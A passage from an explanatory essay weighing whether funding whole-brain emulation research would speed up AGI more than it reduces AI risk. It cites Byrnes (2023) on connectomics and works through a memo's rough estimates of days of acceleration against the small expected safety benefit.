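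Some people who would welcome a finished emulation think that trying to build one is dangerous. They argue that researchers would have to work out parts of the brain, such as how the cortex learns, before they could emulate the whole. AI companies could use a good learning rule immediately, but the safety benefits would come only with a complete and accurate emulation of a human mind. A project that stopped halfway would therefore have helped to make AI more powerful without making it safer.

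The risk grows if researchers use machine learning to fill the gaps in their measurements. Training a model to perform well is easier than training it to work as a human brain does, so the result could become more capable and less human. An emulation with frozen weights would avoid much of the danger but be much less useful.

*Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective* (Byrnes, 2023) argues that wiring diagrams would explain more about the brain's system of rewards and motives than about its learning algorithms, and so would help AI safety more than AI companies. Byrnes hopes that researchers will be slow to reverse-engineer the cortex, and considers achieving whole-brain emulation before AGI desirable but unrealistic.

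The memo's author tried to measure the effect on AI progress. The calculation assumes that neuroscience is responsible for about 3% of progress in AI, and that $100 million would be about 7% of a year's spending on the relevant neuroscience:

0.03 × 0.07 × 365 days ≈ 0.8 days

Spending $100 million on emulation would therefore bring AGI forward by about a day, with a range of 0.2 to 4 days. The 3% is a guess, but it fits the history fairly well. The idea of neural networks came from the brain, but most later advances, including the transformer design behind today's language models, owed little or nothing to neuroscience.

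No project has come close to succeeding, however, so history is a poor guide to what would happen if one did. If $100 million bought a 5% chance of finding a learning rule that brought AGI forward by a year, the expected acceleration would be about 18 days. The calculation is more convincing for the modest projects that funders are likely to support than for the large, successful ones that the critics fear.

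Even a day may be too much if the benefits are tiny. The memo's author thinks early spending on emulation could reduce the risk from AI only in a world that had halted AI development and had a real use for emulations, and puts the chance of that at about 1%. In that world, $100 million might add 0.3 percentage points to the chance that emulations arrive before the halt collapses, and their arrival might reduce the risk of catastrophe by 10 percentage points:

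0.01 × 0.003 × 0.1 = 3 in a million

If each extra year of preparation before AGI reduces the risk by one percentage point, losing 0.8 days would add about 22 in a million to the risk, seven times the benefit. All of these inputs are guesses, and a different value for a year of preparation could reverse the result. Even so, by the memo's own figures, the benefit is small enough that a delay of a day, which the author treats as negligible, could outweigh it.
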